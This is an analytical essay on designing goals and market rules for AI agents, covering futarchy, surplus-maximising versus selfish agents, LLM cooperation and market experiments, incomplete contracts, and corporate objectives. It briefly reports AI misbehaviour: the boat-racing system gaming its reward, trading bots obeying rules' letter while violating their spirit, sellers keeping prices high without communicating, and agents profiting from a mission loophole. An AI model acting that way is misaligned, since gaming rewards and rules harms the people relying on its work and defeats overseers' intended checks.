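Robin Hanson's *Futarchy* would let a measure of output guide government. Elected representatives would define national welfare and measure it after the fact, while speculators would bet on which policies will raise it. Suppose parliament is considering a new port. Traders bet on future welfare in two markets, one for the case where the port is built and one for the case where it is not. The organisers cancel the bets in the market for the case that does not happen. If prices imply a welfare score of 103 with the port and 101 without it, the government builds the port.

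Hanson proposes to start from GDP and improve it into what he calls GDP+. In his longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, he concedes that GDP leaves out many things, but argues that a nation which consistently chose the best policies for GDP would probably be much richer and happier within a few decades than it otherwise would be. This argument is strong for the many countries that are poor partly because of bad policies. He also recommends including every factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the available measures are noisy.

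This would fix some of the worst omissions, such as leisure. Random noise in the measure need not do much harm, but distortion by policy is more dangerous, because the speculators earn money by predicting the official number. If a subsidy for swapping childcare would raise GDP+ without helping anyone, honest and well-informed traders would bet in its favour. The representatives could correct the definition, but only if they noticed the problem, and traders who had bet on the old definition would have a reason to oppose the change.

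### Machines that make machines

Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2023), whose work Hadfield and Koh discuss, model an economy in which output ends up contributing nothing to human welfare. Machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some are mutants that copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers can't reliably tell them from ordinary machines, so prices can't steer resources away from them. If 1% of machines start as mutants and each leaves twice as many copies as an ordinary machine, mutants are in the majority after seven generations and make up 99% after fourteen. In every stable outcome of the model, all economic activity ends up as AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

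GDP could grow throughout. Suppose each machine produces $10 of output a year, whatever it makes:

| | Machines | Goods for people | New machines | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Later | 10,000 | $500 | $99,500 | $100,000 |

In this example, GDP rises tenfold while people's consumption falls by 94%. Statisticians would be following their rules, because a machine that one firm sells to another for long-term use counts as investment. Net product would show the collapse only if the new machines merely replaced old ones. As long as the number of machines keeps growing, net product includes the additions at their market price. Weitzman's result doesn't help either, because it values investment for the consumption it eventually brings, and this investment never brings any.

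The outcome depends on buyers being unable to identify the mutants, so inspection could prevent it. But an agent with a surplus goal could make the same mistake as the accounts if it assessed deals one at a time. A firm that expects to resell a machine for $100 will pay up to $100 for it, and if the machine costs $40 to build, the deal appears to create $60. The next buyer may also be planning to resell it. The $60 is a gain to people only if someone at the end of the chain gets something she wants.

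## The agent's goal or the rules of the market

Someone with a perfect measure of surplus would still have to decide where to use it. One option is to build it into each agent, so that the agent aims for total surplus minus harm to outsiders. The other is to let agents serve their principals, and to choose taxes, laws and trading rules that make it profitable to create value.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network but also increases political polarisation. If the operator didn't foresee the polarisation and is dismayed by it, direct alignment has failed. If the operator learns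 about it and changes nothing, the system is doing what the operator wants, and social alignment has failed. A net value goal is an attempt to build social alignment into the agent.

### Who would hire a surplus agent

A buyer's agent that cares only about total surplus has no reason to haggle. In the $70 sale, the total surplus is $60 at any price from $40 to $100, so if the seller's agent asks for $99, the buyer's agent can accept. It also has no reason to hide that the buyer would pay $100. If another customer values the item at $110, the agent should let him have it, even though the buyer it represents then gets nothing.

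The table compares surplus agents with selfish ones, which care only about their principal's gain. It assumes that two surplus agents settle on $70, that a selfish agent leaves a surplus agent's principal $1, and that two selfish agents agree on $70 four times out of five and otherwise walk away.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
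| Surplus | Surplus | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Surplus | Selfish | $1 | $59 | $60 |
| Selfish | Surplus | $59 | $1 | $60 |
| Selfish | Selfish | $24 | $24 | $48 |

Each side does better with a selfish agent, whatever the other side uses. Yet if both use selfish agents, each ends up $6 worse off than if both used surplus agents. The buyer can't fix this alone, because switching to a surplus agent would cost her $23 per purchase if the seller kept his selfish one.

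An agent that maximizes total surplus suits a principal who cares about both sides of the deal. When two divisions of one company trade, the price only moves money within the company, so the owner wants the largest total gain. A city that assigns school places is in a similar position. Most buyers and sellers, though, pay an agent in large part to take their side on price.

A compromise is to let the agent bargain for its principal but subtract any harm to outsiders from the principal's gain. When both sides' agents do this, they can block a worthwhile sale by counting the harm twice. Suppose the smoke from making the item does $35 of harm. If both agents subtract the full amount, the buyer's agent will pay no more than $65 and the seller's will take no less than $75, so there is no sale, even though it would have created $25 of value after counting the smoke. The agents would get the right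 answer if each counted half the harm, but only if each knew that the other was doing the same. A $35 tax on the seller avoids the problem because the traders pay it only once.

### What rules can do

Taxes and trading rules also apply to agents whose developers don't care about the common good. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde points out that agents on an open platform come from many providers and serve people with different aims. The platform's operator can't assume that the agents all have the same moral instructions, or that such instructions will survive competition.

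Tewolde and his co-workers tested the alternative in CoopEval. Six language models played social dilemmas, games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. A score of 0 is the result when everyone is selfish, and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates fully. The researchers then simulated competition between the models, in which those that earned more became more common.

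| Rules of the game | Score with equal numbers of each model | Score after competition |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Players can hand their decision to a mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Players can sign contracts with payments | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without added rules, GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated, and competition eliminated it. A surplus agent among selfish ones would face the same pressure. Contracts and mediation reversed the effect by making cooperators earn more. Showing players each other's past behaviour helped much less. Two versions of this scored 0.321 and 0.227 before competition, and the one that gave players more information did worse.

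These scores count only the players' own gains. Sellers who agree on a minimum price are also cooperating, but their customers pay more as a result. Tewolde therefore wants future tests to measure whom cooperation harms.

Trading rules can make a large difference even when every agent pursues only its own gain. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) changed only the rules of exchange in a market with four buyers and four sellers. The buyers valued the item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85, and each agent's payoff was its own gain. The best outcome was three trades with a total surplus of 120. Four language models each played ten five-round markets under every rule.

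| Rule | How agents trade | Share of possible surplus | Trades per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit sealed offers, and the organiser matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in turn and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices | Each buyer picks a price or passes | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices | Each seller picks a price or passes | 66.2% | 1.41 |
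| Bargaining in pairs | Random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4% | 1.91 |

Bargaining in pairs produced more trades than posted prices but less surplus, probably because random pairing often matches buyers with the wrong sellers. If a buyer who values the item at 50 is paired with a seller whose cost is 30, their trade creates a surplus of 20, and the buyer who values it at 100 is left with a higher-cost seller.

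The two posted-price rules created almost the same surplus but divided it differently. Buyers received 83.7% of it when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers did. The side that posted prices tended to make offers generous enough for the other side to accept.

No single rule was best for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible surplus in the call market and 35.2% in the continuous double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 63.8% and 81.4%. Chupilkin tested only one set of values and costs, and newer models have since replaced all four models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other markets. Still, an operator has good reason to retest its rules whenever the agents change.

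Someone also has to decide which agents may enter. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user who wants an AI agent to operate her account on a platform. Suppose she and the agent's developer would have to spend $30 to adapt the agent to the platform, and the agent would then create $50 of value. If the platform can block the agent at any time, it can wait until they have spent the money and then demand half of the $50. They expect to keep only $25, so they don't invest, and $20 of net value is lost. Giving the user full control solves this problem but leaves the developer with too little reason to prevent harm to others, such as leaks of other users' data.

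Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. A platform would have to admit any agent that meets set standards on matters such as security and user consent, and could refuse the rest. This requires audits that can distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones. If the platform writes the standards, it could make them too strict for any competitor's agent to pass.

### Where rules run out

Rule-makers can't anticipate everything an agent might do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares in detail an AI system's reward to a contract. People leave things out of contracts because they don't think of every situation, because writing more terms is expensive, or because a court could not check whether the parties had kept to a term. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop. Developers leave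 gaps in rewards for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system went round in circles hitting targets without finishing the race.

Laws have gaps too. A ban on price-fixing agreements doesn't clearly cover the sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment, who kept prices high without communicating. Liability works only when victims sue. If an agent does $100 of harm to each victim but only one in four finds out who caused it and sues, its operator can expect to pay $25 per victim, and an agent that maximizes only profit will count the harm as $25. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, warn of trading bots that obey the letter of financial regulations while violating their spirit. They add that democratic correction takes years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

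People handle gaps in their contracts by drawing on shared expectations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around it, because she knows that her employer, a court and her colleagues would blame her for breaking it. Adding "never break anything" to the robot's instructions would not be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured patients, most people would want the robot to break the vase rather than arrive late.

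Net value is a reasonable first guess in such cases. Walking around a $200 vase takes a few cents' worth of time, and a delay in treating a patient could do far more than $200 worth of harm. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also imagine that the vase is sacred to the patients, in which case its price is a poor measure of what breaking it would mean to them. They don't think developers can write every community's values into an agent. They want agents that can find out what the surrounding laws and customs require, as the human worker does.

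Stronger incentives can make the gaps worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a repair shop that paid mechanics for each repair, which encouraged them to mislead customers about what needed fixing. It is easy to count repairs but hard to measure how honest a diagnosis is. In such cases it can be better to reward the measurable part less. A developer who can measure an agent's sales but not its honesty might do well to accept slightly lower sales.

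Agents therefore need some norms of their own, even in a well-regulated market. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose norms directly on AI systems as well as on the people who operate them. Norms imposed on AI systems can also be easier to enforce. Bias was hard to prove when individual loan officers made lending decisions, but a regulator can test an algorithm on thousands of applications.

### A goal with limits

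The simplest mixed design gives an agent its principal's goal and a list of things it may not do. Milton Friedman's defence of profit had this form. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, recall that he wanted managers to make money "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", rules he took to include ethical custom as well as law.

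Such an agent can haggle, so people will hire it, and it doesn't need to know what the item is worth to anyone else. The limits need not reduce its earnings much. In Andon Labs' vending-machine test, the model that never lied earned the most.

This design also leaves room for disagreement. As Korinek and Balwit explain, no voting method can turn everyone's preferences into one consistent ranking of all options without serious flaws. But people agree on many important comparisons, for example that saving lives is good. Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially aligned if it never goes against these points of agreement. Under this standard, two companies can compete fiercely even though each one's gains hurt the other, because most societies accept competition within the law. A net value score ranks every option, which requires settling disputed questions, such as whether a rich person's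 dollar counts as much as a poor person's.

This approach gives the agent no reason to avoid harm within the limits. If a factory may release 100 kilograms of waste a day and each kilogram does $2 of damage, its agent will release all 100 to save $5 on filters, even though this costs others $200. The list of limits is also incomplete, for the same reasons that any contract is.

A public body could instead give its agent the goal of maximizing surplus, with welfare weights and fixed limits on harm. Suppose a city has one repair crew after a storm. Restoring power to an office district is worth $10,000 to its firms, and restoring it to a poor housing estate is worth $4,000 to its residents. If the city gives a dollar to the residents three times the weight of a dollar to the firms, the estate scores 12,000 against the district's 10,000 and comes first. A limit on harm would rule out a plan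 that saves $50,000 but contaminates the drinking water, whatever its score.

This answers most of the objections to plain surplus, but it needs more information than any other design here. The city has to know what each option is worth, what it costs, how much money the people affected have and where the dangerous limits are. The weights also give every group a reason to lobby. As in the courier example, the agent should use the weights only to decide who gets what, without changing prices.

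### Firms that aim at more than profit

A private firm could adopt total surplus as its aim. Fleurbaey and Ponthière (2022), in *The stakeholder corporation and social welfare*, define a firm's contribution to society as total surplus, including the gains of its workers and suppliers, minus harm to outsiders. The standard objection is that nobody can measure this contribution, so managers could justify almost any decision by pointing to a benefit for somebody. Fleurbaey and Ponthière reply that a firm can maximise its contribution without measuring it, by treating current prices as fixed and maximising profit minus a charge for any harm to outsiders.

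Suppose an item costs $40 to make, nobody would buy it at $100, and each $1 off the price brings one more customer. An ordinary profit-maximiser charges $70, because selling more would require lowering the price for everyone. An agent that treats the $70 as fixed expects a $30 profit from one more unit, so it makes another. It has to lower the price to sell the extra units, and it keeps increasing output until the price reaches $40.

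| The firm's aim | Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary profit | $70 | 30 | $450 | $900 | $1,350 |
| Profit with prices treated as fixed | $40 | 60 | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |

Fleurbaey gives the general result for this textbook case in *Why corporate purpose matters*: using market power halves output and cuts total surplus by 25%. The agent needs to know only the current price and the cost of one more unit, and an auditor can check both. This is a strong answer to the measurement problem and keeps the single goal Jensen asked for.

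The rule works poorly when set-up costs are large. If the firm in the example also had to spend $500 on equipment, a price of $40 would never cover that cost. Fleurbaey and Ponthière let a firm enter a market only if it can avoid a loss, so this firm would stay out, even though it could create $1,300 of surplus. Software often has costs like these, because writing it is expensive and each copy costs almost nothing.

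Fleurbaey trusts neither governments nor firms to set the charge for harm properly, and suggests giving civil society groups some power to press for particular levels. A firm that counts its own customers' surplus also has a reason to win customers from rivals, so it is likely to spend too much on advertising and on differentiating its product.

Competition is probably the biggest threat. Fleurbaey and Ponthière find that society would be better off if every firm followed their rule, but that profit-maximisers have the advantage when the two compete. A firm that makes little profit is the first to fail when costs rise. It is also a tempting takeover target, because an investor could buy the firm in the example, raise the price to $70 and collect $900. If an AI agent sets the prices, raising them might take only a one-line change to its instructions. Customers who care how a firm behaves can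 keep it in business. Otherwise, the rule has to apply to every firm, which makes it part of the market's rules.

Hart and Zingales argue that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, which includes ethical concerns as well as wealth. They suggest that someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage would want her company to do the same. Friedman argued that companies should make money and let their owners do good with it. That works for charity, since shareholders can give away dividends as easily as the company can give away profits, but it works badly when a company causes harm that its owners can't undo. For example, shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve less by donating Walmart's profits to gun control than by having Walmart stop selling high-capacity magazines.

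In their model, each shareholder puts a weight λ between 0 and 1 on damage to others, and votes for the cleaner option if

profit given up < λ × damage prevented

If a cleaner process costs $3 million in profit and prevents $10 million of damage, shareholders with a λ above 0.3 vote for it. The size of a shareholder's stake doesn't affect her vote, because her share of the lost profit and her share of the responsibility both grow in proportion to it.

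An AI agent could ask its principal for λ and apply it to every purchase. It would be loyal to her while giving outsiders some weight, but only as much as she does. It would also have to estimate the damage to them. If most principals choose a λ near zero, little changes. Hart and Zingales also accept that managers could pass off their own interests as ethics. A badly designed agent could similarly justify a poor deal by claiming that the deal prevented some harm.

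Asking the principal matters because, in this model, people give weight to harm only when they feel responsible for the decision. A person who would vote for the clean process will willingly hold shares in a polluting company if she had no say in which process it chose. An agent that makes thousands of decisions without consulting anyone could therefore leave its principal feeling responsible for none of them.

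### Paying for results

With the intermediaries that the Meaning Alignment Institute proposes, sellers would be paid for results, as they already are in some industries. Airlines can pay for engine maintenance by the hour of flying, and cloud computing contracts tie payment to how much of the time the service is running. The institute observes that such contracts are common only where results are easy to quantify and cheap to check, and where neither side knows much more than the other. It expects AI to extend them to results that now require long interviews to assess.

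In the institute's car-repair example, the customer doesn't have to judge the mechanics herself, because each garage offers a minimum and a maximum price and what it receives depends on how well the car runs afterwards. Suppose the minimum is $300, the maximum is $600 and a proper repair costs $500. A garage whose repairs last nine times out of ten receives $570 on average and makes a $70 profit. One whose repairs last half the time receives $450 on average and loses $50, so it has a reason to improve or stay out of the market.

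The intermediary needs to know what each customer wanted, whether she got it, and how much the garage contributed to the result. A careless driver can ruin a good repair, and the institute expects some garages to bribe customers for good reports. Checking also has to be cheap compared with the gain, so a $20 interview makes no sense for a purchase that creates $15 of surplus. Garages may have to wait two years for full payment, so the scheme includes financing, which adds another cost.

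Edelman and colleagues also support such intermediaries. The open problems they list include how to measure qualitative benefits and how to divide long-term risk between buyers and sellers. They mention a simpler alternative, which is a higher tax on activities that work against people's interests, such as selling addictive products. A tax doesn't require a contract for each customer, but someone still has to decide which products count as addictive.

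### Equal budgets and missions

Tomašev and colleagues propose changing the money that agents trade with. Their auctions are based on an idea from Ronald Dworkin, the critic of wealth maximisation. Every user receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

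If the courier sold its last evening slot this way and each customer had 100 credits for the month, the woman with asthma might bid 80 for her medicine. The richer customer might bid 10 for his wine and save the rest for something he cares about more. The woman would get the slot, and the courier wouldn't need to know anyone's income or choose a welfare weight.

The organiser has to check that each account belongs to a different person, so that nobody collects several budgets. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that people without agents would need some other arrangement. People's needs also differ, so someone who needs medicine every week will run out of credits sooner than someone who needs it once. If people can sell credits for dollars, a rich customer can buy enough to win any auction he likes, although the sellers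 at least receive the money.

In a mission economy, a government or other public process chooses a goal, such as reducing plastic pollution, and many agents earn currency for contributing to it. These payments could fund work that ordinary markets neglect because no single customer will buy it. The approach requires a clear objective and a way to verify contributions, but not an estimate of everybody's surplus.

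Tomašev and colleagues themselves report several criticisms of earlier missions run by governments. Officials may define a complicated problem too simply or favour particular companies, and progress on one goal can set back another, as when an environmental policy slows growth in poor countries. Agents may also earn the reward without doing the work. If a mission pays $1 for every kilogram of plastic handed in, and new plastic costs 90 cents, an agent can profit by buying new plastic and handing it in. Paying for a cleaner river would remove this loophole, but someone would then have to work out how much of the improvement each agent caused.
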